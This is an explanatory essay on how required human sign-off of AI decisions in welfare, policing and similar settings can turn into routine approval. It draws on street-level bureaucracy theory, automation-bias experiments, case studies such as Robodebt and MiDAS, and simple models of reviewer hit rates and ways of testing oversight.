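# Human sign-off on AI decisions: when review becomes routine approval

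## What is a human sign-off meant to do, and what makes it a rubber stamp?

Human sign-off is a person's recorded approval, which an organisation requires before an AI system's output takes effect. Welfare agencies, courts, police forces, hospitals and lenders all use some version of it, and it has become a common condition for government use of algorithms. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, collected 41 policy documents from around the world that call for such oversight in the public sector. He found that these policies rest on the assumption that people are able to oversee algorithms, which policymakers had seldom tested.

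For example, a benefits officer in a welfare agency might review claims with the help of an AI system. The system compares each claim with tax and employment records and proposes paying or refusing it. The officer opens the file and either approves the proposal or enters an *override*, a decision to reject or change it. No payment or refusal letter goes out until the officer has decided. With 1,000 claims a month and about 150 hours to review them, the officer has about nine minutes for each.

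The agency wants claimants in the same position to get the same answer, but it also wants the officer to judge each claim on its own facts. These instructions are *conflicting mandates*. The second gives the officer *discretion*, the freedom to decide a case on its facts, but nine minutes is too short to use that freedom on every file. The officer may fall back on a *simplifying routine*, a habitual shortcut that lets a worker get through more cases than careful judgement allows, such as reading closely only the claims above a certain sum. *Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's answer instead of looking for evidence oneself, makes approval easier still. So does *approval fatigue*, the decline in attention after many approval requests in a row. An officer who studies claim 12 may barely glance at claim 212.

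A *rubber stamp* is an approval that the reviewer would have given whether or not the output was right. A single signed file is no evidence either way, because it doesn't show what the reviewer would have done if the output had been different. When a system is good, most approvals of its outputs are correct even if the reviewer was careless.

An entire office can work by rubber stamp and still have a signature on every file. In such *formal compliance*, the office meets the rule on paper, but nobody does the work the rule is meant to secure. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes how reviewers with more work than they can handle keep approving decisions and reporting the same throughput, so the institution appears to function. For example, Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, matched tax data against the income that benefit claimants had reported and raised debts where the two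 differed. Staff were formally responsible for validating the debt notices. But according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, many of them processed the notices without proper review, under targets that put volume ahead of accuracy.

### The jobs a sign-off has to do

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, list nine roles that policymakers may have in mind when they add a person to an automated decision, and note that policymakers rarely say which they want. For the benefits officer, the most obvious role is catching errors. Michigan's unemployment insurance agency once ran a fraud-detection system, MiDAS, with no person involved. It flagged claimants, sent them questionnaires, charged them with fraud and, if they did not answer, began taking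 money from their wages and tax refunds. A later audit found that 93% of its fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44% where a human reviewer had taken part. The gap suggests that reviewers stopped many false accusations, although the two sets of cases may have differed in other ways. Many false accusations still got past review. After a class action, the state committed to involving a person in every fraud determination.

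Another job is to fit the decision to the person, because a proposal can follow the rules correctly and still be wrong for a particular claimant. Crootof and colleagues give the medical example of software that estimates a treatment's risk on the assumption that blood transfusions are available, which makes the estimate wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses them. A physician who knows the patient can adjust for this. In a welfare office, the equivalent might be hardship that no document records. But an officer who tailors every decision gives up the fairness of treating like cases alike, and may add errors that the system would not have made.

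The sign-off also names someone who answers for the decision. A claimant can complain to that officer, and a court or an employer can hold the officer responsible. Other roles on the list include giving reasons to the people affected, showing them respect, slowing a fast system down and preserving jobs. Another is merely to serve as proof that something has been done about the risks of automation, and Crootof and colleagues suspect that many human reviewers now serve this purpose.

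These jobs call for different powers. An officer who is there to correct errors must be able to change the result. One who is there to explain decisions needs to understand how the system reached them, but doesn't need the power to change them. One who is there to take the blame may only need to be present. An officer can also have formal authority to override a system but be unable to use it in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that received different levels of support. Advisers were entitled to override it, but the EDPS reports that they had excessive workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to intervene, and that local managers in some instances discouraged or prohibited overrides.

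### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the nearest human operator in a complex automated system can absorb the moral and legal blame for a failure they had little control over. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's version, the operator takes the blame and the technological system is protected, which may happen by accident or by intention. A related term, "liability sponge", covers anyone who absorbs blame in this way, while "moral crumple zone" adds that doing so shields someone or something else.

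Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Less than two weeks later, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* attributed the accident primarily to human error. Elish accepts that the operators made things worse, but they did so because they had wrong information. The plant's managers had also known for weeks about trouble with the pipe where the accident began and had chosen not to shut the reactor down.

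Crootof and colleagues describe a naval accident that follows the same pattern. In 2017 the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* collided with another vessel, killing ten sailors. The ship's new navigation system had proved prone to errors, and the captain ran it in manual mode, unaware that this removed safeguards and let steering control pass between stations unnoticed. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the system across its destroyers.

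The benefits officer is exposed to the same treatment on a smaller scale. If a wrongful refusal leads to an eviction, the officer's name is on the file, but the names of the vendor and the manager who set the length of the queue may not be. Green argues that human oversight policies in general let vendors and agencies shift accountability for an algorithm's harms onto lower-level staff. An organisation can therefore have a reason to keep a sign-off that catches no errors, because the signature shifts blame to the reviewer whether or not anyone read the file. Crootof and colleagues still consider it legitimate to hold reviewers responsible where those reviewers have the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision.

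### Why a high approval rate proves nothing by itself

The easiest figure to get about any sign-off is the share of proposals that reviewers approve. In Spain, police officers use an algorithm called VioGén to assess the risk of domestic violence, and an external audit found that they followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS says this may reflect trust in the tool, but it also questions how far the officers were using their own judgement. Nobody can settle this from the 95% figure without knowing how often VioGén was wrong, and in which cases.

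Suppose the AI is wrong on 30 of the officer's 1,000 yes-or-no claims, and an override flips the answer. Three reviewers handle the same queue. Reviewer A overrides exactly the 30 wrong proposals. Reviewer B overrides 30 proposals at random, of which about one (3% of 30) is wrong and about 29 are right. Reviewer C approves everything.

| Reviewer | Overrides | AI errors caught | New errors made | Errors left | Approval rate |
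|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 97% |
| B | 30 | about 1 | about 29 | about 58 | 97% |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 100% |

A and B have the same approval rate, but A leaves no errors, while B nearly doubles the number the AI made. C looks the laziest but does less damage than B. A manager who saw only the approval rates would praise A and B equally and discipline C.

Two other measures do separate the reviewers. The *hit rate* is the share of the system's wrong outputs that the reviewer catches, and the *false override rate* is the share of its right outputs that the reviewer changes. These are 100% and 0% for A, both 3% for B, and both zero for C. A reviewer whose two rates are equal is as likely to approve a wrong output as a right one, and over a long run of cases that makes the reviewer a rubber stamp. B is therefore as much a rubber stamp as C, despite the 30 overrides.

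*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) draws on signal detection theory, the branch of psychology that studies how people pick out a signal against noise. The theory separates a person's ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones from their general readiness to object. An employer who demands more overrides may make reviewers readier to object without making them better at spotting errors.

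Some guidance on oversight already allows for this. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high correction rate does not prove good oversight and asks for qualitative review of individual cases alongside the numbers. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software security, proposes comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate, on the reasoning that an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing. That comparison would expose C over 1,000 cases, but it would pass B. It can also mislead on short runs. If the AI is wrong in one case in 200, a batch of 100 has a 61% chance of containing no errors, in which case approving every decision is correct.

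### When review removes errors and when it adds them

Let p be the AI's error rate, h the reviewer's hit rate and f the false override rate. In a share p of cases the AI is wrong, and the reviewer repairs a fraction h of those. In the remaining share, 1 − p, the AI is right, and the reviewer spoils a fraction f. The number of errors that review removes per case is therefore

p·h − (1 − p)·f

Review reduces errors only if this is positive, that is, if h is greater than f·(1 − p)/p. If a careful officer wrongly changes only 1% of the right proposals and the AI is wrong in 3% of cases, the officer must catch more than about 32% of the AI's errors for review to reduce the total. If the AI is wrong in 0.5% of cases, the required hit rate is 199%, which is impossible. A thousand claims then contain five AI errors. An officer with a perfect hit rate corrects all five but spoils about ten of the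 other 995, so claimants end up with about ten wrong decisions instead of five. At a false override rate of 1%, even perfect detection no longer reduces errors once the AI's error rate falls below about 1%.

The formula treats an override as a switch between two answers. When there are more than two, it overstates how well the reviewer performs, because the reviewer may replace one wrong answer with another.

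It also treats both kinds of error as equally bad, which they seldom are in a welfare office. Suppose the officer sees only proposed refusals. An AI error is then a refusal to someone entitled to the money, and a false override is a payment to someone who is not. If the agency regards a wrongful refusal as ten times as bad as a wrongful payment, the first term of the formula is multiplied by ten and the required hit rate falls to a tenth of its former value: about 3% when the AI errs in 3% of cases, and about 20% when it errs in 0.5%. Review is now worth having in both situations. In a queue of proposed payments, the same weights make review harder to justify, because a false override there takes money from someone entitled to it. At an AI error rate of 3%, even an officer who catches every mistaken payment does net harm unless the false override rate stays below about 0.3%. An agency with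 these priorities has grounds to send refusals to a person and let payments through without review.

Review also takes time. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) considers review worthwhile only when it lowers the chance of an error by more than c/L, where c is the cost of one review and L is the cost of one error. In the notation used here, p·h − (1 − p)·f must exceed c/L. Both c and L can be expressed in minutes of work, the unit Lijo (2026) uses in *Counting the Bandages* for errors that slip through AI-assisted work. An officer who catches 90% of errors, with f at 1% and p at 3%, removes a net one error in about 58 reviews. At nine minutes per review, that takes about 520 minutes, so review is worthwhile if a wrong decision does more harm than the loss of nearly nine hours of an officer's time. A wrong decision about a family's rent money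 very probably does that much harm, but a misspelt street name does not.

### How to find out whether a sign-off is a rubber stamp

All of these calculations need h and f, and an ordinary case file contains neither. Auditors can avoid this problem by using a checklist, with items such as whether the reviewer has been trained and whether there is a stop button. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) points out that an organisation can satisfy such a checklist without its reviewers being effective. Auditors can instead test whether reviewers catch errors, but this is expensive, requires people trained to run such studies, and produces results that may not apply in other settings.

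The most direct test is a *seeded test case*, a case with a known error that the organisation slips into the queue to see whether the reviewer catches it. Some papers call it a sentinel task. Airport security has a version of it in Threat Image Projection: software inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and then tells the screener whether he or she found or missed them. The share of seeded errors that a reviewer catches is an estimate of the hit rate, but a rough one when the seeds are few. An officer who catches 16 of 20 has a measured hit rate of 80%, and a true one that could plausibly lie anywhere between 56% and 94%. Wrong cases alone also reveal nothing about false overrides, so the set has to include cases known to be right. Reviewers who learn to recognise the seeds will pass the test and nothing else, and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* accordingly recommends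 keeping test sets secret and rotating them. (Paying reviewers for the seeds they catch has effects of its own, which a later section takes up.)

A harder problem is whether the seeded errors resemble the AI's real mistakes. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026), people checked the false matches of four commercial face recognition algorithms. The share of false matches they accepted varied nearly twofold between algorithms, even when the algorithms were about equally accurate. Reviewers' hit rate on one set of errors may therefore be a poor guide to their hit rate on another, and an agency that changes its AI system should measure it again.

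Blind second review uses the system's real errors instead of invented cases. A second officer decides a sample of the same claims without seeing the first officer's decision or, ideally, the AI's proposal, and the agency compares the results. The comparison can show both missed errors and false overrides. When errors are rare, though, it takes many reviews. Lijo calculates that certifying an error rate below q with 95% confidence takes about 3/q audited cases with no failures. To show that fewer than one signed-off claim in 200 is wrong, the agency would need about 600 second reviews, none of which found an error. The second officer also makes mistakes, and where a decision depends on discretion, two careful people may disagree without either being wrong. As EDPS notes, harm may already have occurred by the time a reviewer looks at the sample, and people outside the sample get no correction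 from it.

Time per case is the easiest measure to collect, since most case systems already log it. Very short times are informative, because an officer who approves a forty-page file in four seconds can't have read it. Longer times are much harder to interpret. Lijo imagines two analysts who receive the same AI draft of a brief. One checks it against the source documents, finds two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes, while the other likes the draft and finishes in six. The times alone don't show what either review achieved. An officer might also spend nine minutes on a file and learn nothing from it, or leave it open over lunch. Once staff know that managers watch the log, they can produce slow approvals as easily as fast ones.

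One advantage of counting reversals on appeal is that an outsider has looked at each case again, but the count covers only people who appeal. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* observes that people may not object because they do not know the procedure or fear that objecting will count against them, and it advises against judging an appeals process by the number of cases alone. The Michigan system sent questionnaires to mailboxes that claimants often did not monitor, then treated silence as grounds to collect. Appeals also miss payments made by mistake, because the claimants who receive them have little reason to complain.

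## Why do demands for both consistency and individual judgement produce routines?

Reviewers may approve without looking because of the conditions of their work, and not because they are lazy or badly trained. Political scientists gave this explanation for much the same behaviour in courts, schools and welfare offices decades before AI systems began proposing decisions. The main theory comes from Michael Lipsky's *Toward a Theory of Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1969). It defines a street-level bureaucrat as a public employee who constantly deals with citizens, can greatly affect their lives and has a fair amount of independence. Lipsky began with police officers, teachers and lower-court judges, and his book *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) extended the theory to welfare workers, public defenders and housing inspectors, among others.

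Lipsky distinguishes two kinds of shortcut, simplifications and routines. A simplification is a mental category that makes a situation easier to take in, such as "wise guy", a police officer's label for a suspect who shows no respect. A routine is a habitual way of getting a task done, such as deciding on bail without knowing the defendant's background. The benefits officer's simplifying routines would combine an idea of what a safe claim looks like with a habit of approving claims that fit it.

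### How the pressure builds up

Time is the most obvious shortage. Lipsky cites an observer who found that one criminal court handled 72% of its cases in a minute or less. Legal services lawyers were responsible for 80 to 100 clients but might be actively working on only a dozen or so cases. Street-level workers must also decide cases before they have time to work out whether further enquiry is likely to help, which other officials can at least sometimes do. The benefits officer has the same difficulty, because a claim that needs forty minutes may look like any other until someone reads it.

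Hiring more staff helps less than one might expect, because demand for a free public service tends to grow until it uses up the supply. Lipsky compares this to the Long Island Expressway, where each new lane attracted more drivers until traffic was as slow as before. An agency with extra staff usually serves more people at the same standard as before. Even when workloads do fall, the change can be too small to affect how anyone works. In a school of 300 pupils with classes of 30, for example, one more teacher reduces the average class only to about 27.

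We can only infer whether AI review follows the same course. Managers control the length of an officer's queue, whereas the length of a traffic jam depends on the drivers themselves. If software halves the time needed to prepare a decision, managers can let officers use the time saved to read more closely, or give them twice as many files. Lipsky's account suggests that an agency under budget pressure will choose more files, but doesn't show that it must. *Street-Level Bureaucracy, Management and the Corrupted World of Service*, a critique of his theory, draws on a qualitative study to argue that he left out the discretion of senior managers, who help to create the shortages and confusion that front-line staff face.

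The goals of the work are also vague or in conflict. Welfare agencies are supposed to support people's incomes and also reduce their dependence on that support, and legislators who cannot settle such a conflict often pass it on to the agency. Zacka (2018) lists four things the public expects of front-line officials in general: efficiency, fairness, responsiveness to individual needs and respect. Each is sensible, but when resources are scarce, attending to one often means falling short on another.

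Finally, supervisors find it hard to tell who is doing the job well. They can count arrests or closed cases, but the counts do not show whether an arrest was fair or a case was handled well. Staff then adjust their work to what is counted. When one employment agency began to judge its counsellors by their placement rates, the counsellors shifted their efforts to the job seekers who were easiest to place. This condition applies only partly to AI review. If a claim has a right answer, an agency can plant test cases with known errors and measure how many its officers catch, which Lipsky's police sergeants and school principals mostly could not do. But when an officer must judge hardship or good faith, quality is about as hard to measure as it was in 1980.

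Lipsky assumes that most street-level workers are trying to do a good job in some way, and that they use routines to manage it. But he also says that idealistic teachers and lawyers tend to resign when they cannot bear the gap between the job as described and the job as done, and he concludes that agencies keep the staff whom this gap bothers least. If the same happens in AI review, the officers who object to nine minutes per claim will be the first to leave, and their successors may think that pace is normal.

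### Uniform rules and individual cases

Lipsky had already observed in his 1969 paper that the public makes conflicting demands on officials, expecting them to treat people impartially and also to treat each case on its own merits. A judge, for example, is under pressure to clear the backlog, yet every defendant expects a day in court.

An agency cannot resolve this conflict by writing better rules. Unusual claims call for individual judgement because the agency cannot state the right response to each in advance, so it has no preferred answer to hold the officer to. Lipsky therefore considers it a contradiction in terms to hold a worker accountable to the agency for giving each client a uniquely fitting response. More rules may even leave more room for choice. Regulations in most American welfare departments of the time were encyclopaedic and constantly changing, so nobody could expect staff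 to follow more than the basic ones. Abolishing discretion would not work either, because people want judges and teachers to respond to special circumstances, so reformers restrict discretion at some times and expand it at others.

Invented figures for the benefits office show how the two instructions produce a routine. Suppose a careful reading takes 40 minutes and a quick look takes three. The officer has 9,000 minutes a month for 1,000 claims, which is enough to read about 162 carefully and glance at the other 838. If the agency halves the number of claims to 500 without cutting the officer's hours, the number of careful readings rises only to about 200, and some 300 claims still get a glance.

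The officer also has to choose which claims to read carefully before reading them, and so relies on a shortcut such as the sum at stake. Two claimants in the same position may then get very different attention, which breaks the rule of treating like cases alike, and most claimants get no individual judgement. Spending nine minutes on every claim would be more consistent, but complicated claims would not get the forty minutes they need.

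### What the routines might look like in AI review

The workers Lipsky studied mostly met their clients in person, and much of his theory concerns physical danger, authority and the handling of angry people. An officer who reviews AI proposals on a screen may never meet a claimant, which removes a source of stress but also of information and sympathy. The routines below come from Lipsky's book, and their counterparts in AI review are inferences from it.

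*Rationing* means limiting how much service people get, or who gets it. Because public agencies can seldom charge for their services, they impose other burdens, such as waiting, paperwork, confusing procedures or humiliating questions. Lipsky mentions a New York welfare office that closed at noon because its staff could not process any more Medicaid applicants that day. In AI review, the scarce service is the officer's attention. An officer could ration it by reading only large claims, or by refusing to reopen a proposal until the claimant sends another document. Claimants who give up instead of sending it don't appear in any count of overrides.

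*Screening* lets someone with less formal authority decide what reaches the worker. Receptionists and clerks tell people where to go and, informally, whether to keep trying. An AI system could screen cases with a confidence score or a red flag. If the officer opens only flagged files, the system has in effect decided the rest, even though the officer is formally supposed to decide every claim. The officer then misses any error that the system makes with high confidence, because those files are not flagged.

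*Rubber-stamping*, in Lipsky's sense, is accepting another's judgement so as to avoid making an independent assessment. He groups it with screening and with referral, the practice of sending a client elsewhere, as ways in which workers pass their decisions to other public workers. An officer who adopts the AI's proposal is doing something similar, with one important difference. A colleague whose judgement the officer borrows can answer questions, remember the claimant and take some of the responsibility. An AI system may produce an explanation on request, but nobody can discipline it or hold it liable, so the responsibility remains with an officer who has not made the judgement. (This is looser than the definition used so far, since a worker with this habit might still balk at an obvious error.)

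Workers also privately redefine the job as one they can do. A judge may settle on punishment or on rehabilitation, and a police officer on keeping order or on enforcing the law. Public defenders push a few cases to trial and settle the rest as best they can, which lets them feel they are doing the job properly for somebody. Lipsky adds that workers hold these private definitions rigidly, because giving one up brings the strain back. A benefits officer might come to see review as checking that every field is complete, or as catching fraud. The officer could then work conscientiously, and honestly tell a manager that the files were being reviewed, yet miss every wrongful refusal.

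The last group of habits is what Lipsky calls "defenses against discretion". Workers deny that they have a choice, with phrases such as "It's the law", even when the rules would allow an exception. Sometimes they say this to end an argument, and sometimes they believe it, because someone with no choice cannot be at fault for the outcome. Agencies can help by removing the choice. In the late 1960s, when the welfare rights movement pressed American caseworkers for discretionary grants for furniture and other items, welfare departments throughout the country abolished the grants. An officer with an AI system can easily use the same defence by telling the claimant that the computer refused the claim, even though this is false under the sign-off rule.

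### Why the AI's answer suits both mandates

Older shortcuts usually met one demand while visibly failing the other. A caseworker who refused every claim with a missing document was consistent but plainly wasn't considering individuals, while one who made exceptions for sympathetic claimants was responsive but could be accused of favouritism. Approving an AI proposal avoids both complaints. The decisions appear consistent because the same system assessed every claim, and they appear to involve individual judgement because a named officer approved each one. If the system writes a few sentences about the claimant's circumstances, the reasons also look individual.

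Using one system for everyone does not guarantee equal treatment, since its output may vary with details that have no bearing on entitlement, such as how a claimant words a letter. An officer who approves everything passes those differences on. The officer's signature shows only that the officer had the opportunity to consider the claimant's facts.

Lipsky saw ideals of individual treatment having a similar effect without any computers. Courts often have little time to give defendants a full hearing, and he argues that the language of defendants' rights supports the legitimacy of those courts whether or not it protects anyone. He says much the same of the theoretical right to appeal against an agency's decision. In 1980 he wrote that society was not prepared to hand decisions about people to machines and programmed formats. Human sign-off can be read as a compromise on that point, though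 he did not discuss this case.

### Only the override needs a reason

Many overloaded officers would still correct an error they noticed, but whether they do depends partly on the effort and personal risk of each choice. Suppose the benefits agency's software accepts an approval with one click but requires a written reason for an override. An officer who wrongly approves a decision has followed the system, as everyone else did, while one who wrongly overrides it has departed from the system alone and signed a statement explaining why.

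Let q be the officer's estimate of the chance that the proposal is wrong. A wrong approval costs the officer a, a wrong override costs w, and writing the reason costs r, all in minutes of trouble. Approving has an expected cost of q·a. Overriding costs r + (1 − q)·w. It therefore pays to override only if

q > (r + w)/(a + w)

If both mistakes cause the same amount of trouble and the officer doesn't have to write a reason for overriding, the threshold for overriding is 50%, and the officer chooses the answer that is more likely to be right. If a wrong approval causes 20 minutes of trouble, a wrong override causes 40, and the reason takes ten minutes to write, the threshold rises to 83%. An officer who is 80% sure that the AI is wrong then approves anyway. If writing the reason takes longer than dealing with a wrong approval, the officer saves time by approving even when certain that the AI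 is wrong.

Real officers also care about claimants, which makes a wrong approval matter more to them and leads them to act on smaller doubts. But the asymmetry affects officers before they have formed any view of the file. Reading it closely takes time and finding an error mainly creates more work, so they have a reason not to look, and if they don't look, they have no doubts to act on.

Lipsky documents one-sided scrutiny of welfare workers during the Nixon administration. The federal government audited them for mistakes in accepting applicants, but its guidelines did not call for an audit of the applicants they had turned away. Workers therefore had a reason to avoid wrongful acceptances but not wrongful refusals. An agency that inspects only overrides would create a similar incentive by making it safer for reviewers to accept the AI's proposal than to override it. When the AI proposes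 a refusal, the safer choice would again be to refuse.

There is still a case for asking officers to explain their overrides, because an override can add errors or favour people the officer likes, and a written reason lets somebody check. But an approval can be just as mistaken, and it leaves nothing comparable to check.

### Why managers may leave things as they are

A manager could discover most of this with a few seeded test cases. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, suggest why organisations often prefer not to look. They argue that many formal structures reflect rules that society regards as the proper way to run an organisation. They call these rules myths, meaning that organisations adopt them because people believe in them, whether or not they improve the work. An organisation that adopts the expected structures gains legitimacy, resources and a better chance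 of survival.

Those structures may not suit the daily work. According to *Institutionalized Organizations*, organisations built around such myths loosen their internal coordination and control to keep their legitimacy. They decouple their formal structures from what staff do, and rely on confidence and good faith instead of close inspection. On this theory, formal compliance is stable because the rule satisfies outsiders while the routine gets the work done, and both can continue as long as nobody compares them.

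Meyer and Rowan were writing about organisations in general, but their description fits human sign-off well. Dozens of government policies now call for human oversight, as Green's survey found, so an agency gains legitimacy by having it. Testing the oversight puts that legitimacy at risk. If the agency plants errors in the review queue and finds that officers catch one in ten, it has documented that its safeguard fails and may have to pay for a better one. Without a test, it can still point to a signature on every file. Lipsky describes management controls that similarly provide a "veneer of accountability" without constraining staff very much.

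Managers may depend on the shortcuts too. Lipsky notes that workers' coping habits can go against an agency's policy and yet be necessary to its survival. If the benefits officer spent forty minutes reading each claim carefully, 225 people would get a decision each month and 775 would wait. A manager who strictly enforced the review rule would soon face complaints from those waiting. The shortcuts can last without anyone being cynical, because the manager sees the queue moving and the officer believes this is the best anyone can do with the time.

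A rule can fail even when people do the work it requires. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, reconsider the usual view of decoupling as a gap between policy and practice. Later research also uses the idea of means–ends decoupling, in which an organisation carries out a measure but its effect is in doubt. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) applies the idea to corporate responsibility programmes and examines their effects on society and the environment. In a welfare office, this kind of decoupling would mean that officers read every file attentively and still miss the AI's errors. This differs from formal compliance, because the officers are doing the work, and it would need a different remedy, since more time or stricter supervision will not help officers who cannot recognise the errors.

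### Two studies of rules and discretion

A study from Stockholm shows how staff behave when they must follow a standard procedure but are also asked to keep treating people as individuals. From 2012 the city's social services introduced a common assessment for people seeking income support. It had more than 100 questions, spread over four interviews that had to be completed within two months of first contact. Staff had to ask every question, but the city encouraged them to reword questions and add their own. In 2015 Swedish researchers held six 90-minute focus groups with 31 staff: ten caseworkers (who were responsible for the applications), nine job coaches (who helped people find work) and twelve managers.

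The job coaches consistently leaned towards treating people as individuals. They put the questions in their own words, fitted the form to the conversation and built relationships with the people they were helping. The caseworkers followed some parts of the procedure rigidly, such as a first telephone interview of 30 to 40 questions that annoyed applicants who had expected a meeting. Under time pressure, staff often ran through the questions mechanically. But caseworkers also bent or worked around the procedure. One described filling in the form, putting it aside and then having the usual conversation, which produced two separate assessments. Another said that two city districts could reach different conclusions from the same completed form.

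The researchers concluded that the form's role in providing legitimacy had become separate from its use in daily work, much as Meyer and Rowan would expect. They warned that clients might get neither the equal treatment that a rigid instrument can offer nor the flexibility of individual assessment. The most useful finding for AI review is that the two occupations used the same instrument differently. A benefits officer who signs decisions has a role closer to the caseworker's than to the job coach's, so officers might show a similar mixture of rigid approvals and private workarounds. That is an inference from a small study in which volunteers described their own behaviour and were not observed at work. The Stockholm form also contained questions for staff to answer, whereas an AI system supplies an answer, so the officer has less to do before approving.

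In *Budgeting Discretion*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) studied caseworkers' actual decisions, using records from homeless services in St. Louis for 2008 to 2014. The caseworkers placed households either in emergency shelter or in transitional housing, which was scarcer and offered more support. No algorithm advised them. The researchers reconstructed the usual practice by fitting a simple decision tree to 34 household characteristics, and counted a placement as an override if it differed from the tree's prediction. They compared each day's overrides with the number of households that had left each kind of accommodation in the previous week.

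Caseworkers' overrides varied with recent vacancies. When about four more households than usual had left transitional housing (one standard deviation), the odds that a caseworker would move a household down from predicted transitional housing to a shelter were 19% lower. When departures from shelters were one standard deviation higher, or about six households, the odds of moving a household down were 16% higher. Moves up into transitional housing were less likely when more households had left shelters and more likely when more had left transitional housing, although the evidence for the second association was weak. The odds of an override were also 24% higher on Mondays than on other weekdays, but the researchers caution that staffing or a different mix of Monday cases could explain this.

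To interpret such patterns, Pokharel and colleagues model a caseworker who must decide when to use a limited number of overrides. With two cases left and one override, the caseworker should use it now only if the gain exceeds the average gain from overriding the last case. If an override is worth 1 point in nine cases out of ten and 41 in the tenth, the average is 5, so the caseworker should let a 1-point case pass and wait. If overrides are always worth 4, 5 or 6 points, the average is again 5, but waiting can gain little, so the caseworker will often act at once. Multiplying all the points by 100 changes none of these choices. In the model, a low override rate can therefore occur even when much is at stake, because the caseworker may be saving overrides for a rare emergency.

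The St. Louis data cannot confirm that caseworkers reason this way. The researchers acknowledge that the link with vacancies would also appear if caseworkers were simply responding to scarcity. Some of the overrides may also reflect flaws in the reconstructed rule. Still, the pattern is hard to explain if reviewers look only at the case. Two similar households could get different placements because of who had moved out the week before, which is inconsistent even if it is a sensible use of an empty room.

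In AI review, the scarce resource would more often be the officer's time or a supervisor's patience with disagreement. Pokharel and colleagues suggest that departing from the default attracts less scrutiny when places are plentiful. If that holds for AI proposals, overrides should become rarer when the queue is long, regardless of the system's error rate. An agency could test this by comparing override rates in its logs for busy and quiet weeks with a similar mix of claims.

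### When a routine is good enough

Defenders of routines can argue that every large organisation needs them and that many are fair. Lipsky partly agrees. He writes that street-level workers at best invent benign ways of mass processing that treat the public fairly and successfully, and at worst fall into favouritism and stereotyping. A fixed routine can also protect people from an official's moods and prejudices, which may affect individual judgement.

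The reply holds when the claims on the quick path are alike in the respects that matter, so that closer reading would change few of the decisions. It also depends on how the routine picks out the exceptions. Suppose that 30 of the 1,000 proposals are wrong and that careful reading always reveals an error. If the officer with time for 162 careful readings picks claims at random, they will contain about five of the errors. If the officer instead picks claims by a feature that predicts errors, and the 162 then contain 20 of them, the same hours of work catch four times as many. Reading the largest claims first works well if errors are more common or more harmful there, but poorly if the worst errors are refusals of small claims from people with no savings.

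Other people must also be able to examine the officer's routine. One of Lipsky's objections to private definitions of the job is that the public can't judge them. If one officer closely reads large claims and a colleague closely reads claims from people with foreign names, each has a routine, but the scrutiny a claim gets depends on which officer receives it. Even an official routine can defeat the purpose of a policy. In the late 1960s American life insurers announced a programme to fund investment in poor black neighbourhoods, then processed the loan applications in their usual way. The money tended to go to applicants who could have obtained credit anyway.

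Approving every AI proposal is the one routine this defence does not cover, because a routine of approving everything cannot pick out exceptions. It treats all files alike and may still give good results if the system is accurate. But the system would produce the same results without an officer, so these benefits are a reason to drop the review, or to keep it openly for some purpose other than catching errors.

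## What do experiments show about people who check an AI's answer?

Overload and one-sided incentives can explain why the benefits officer approves files without reading them. Experiments remove most of those pressures, because participants usually have a few dozen cases at most, no backlog and no manager. If they still accept wrong answers, part of the cause must be how people use advice from a machine.

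In early research using a simulated cockpit, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999, *Does automation bias decision-making?*) gave students a flight task, and gave some of them a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. Students with the computer made errors of omission, missing events it did not point out, and errors of commission, following its recommendation even when fully reliable instruments contradicted it. Students without the computer did better at monitoring. A benefits officer could make an error of omission by opening only flagged files and missing a mistake in an unflagged one, or an error of commission by approving a wrongful refusal.

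Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed earlier research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* and argued that such errors happen because people with several tasks to do shift their attention away from the one a machine seems to be handling. They found the problem in experts as well as novices, and concluded that neither simple practice nor instructions would remove it.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced got about 20% right and the most experienced about 45%.

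### Why people accept a wrong answer

One explanation is anchoring. People who see an answer before working out their own tend to start from it and adjust too little. For example, an officer who sees "refuse" at the top of a file may read an ambiguous bank statement as a sign of hidden income, but would have read it differently if the file had said "pay".

Reviewers can also miss an error through reduced search, meaning they never look at the evidence that would expose it. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* describes a recent experiment on this. In it, 359 people in a laboratory and 81 online worked on seven logic puzzles that had tempting wrong answers, and some could consult a chatbot. The researchers distinguish using a tool to help one reason, as with a calculator, from adopting its judgement as one's own, which they call cognitive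 surrender. In work described by Harvard's engineering school, SEAS, Krzysztof Gajos and Zana Buçinca likewise found that people accept incorrect suggestions in cases they could have decided correctly alone.

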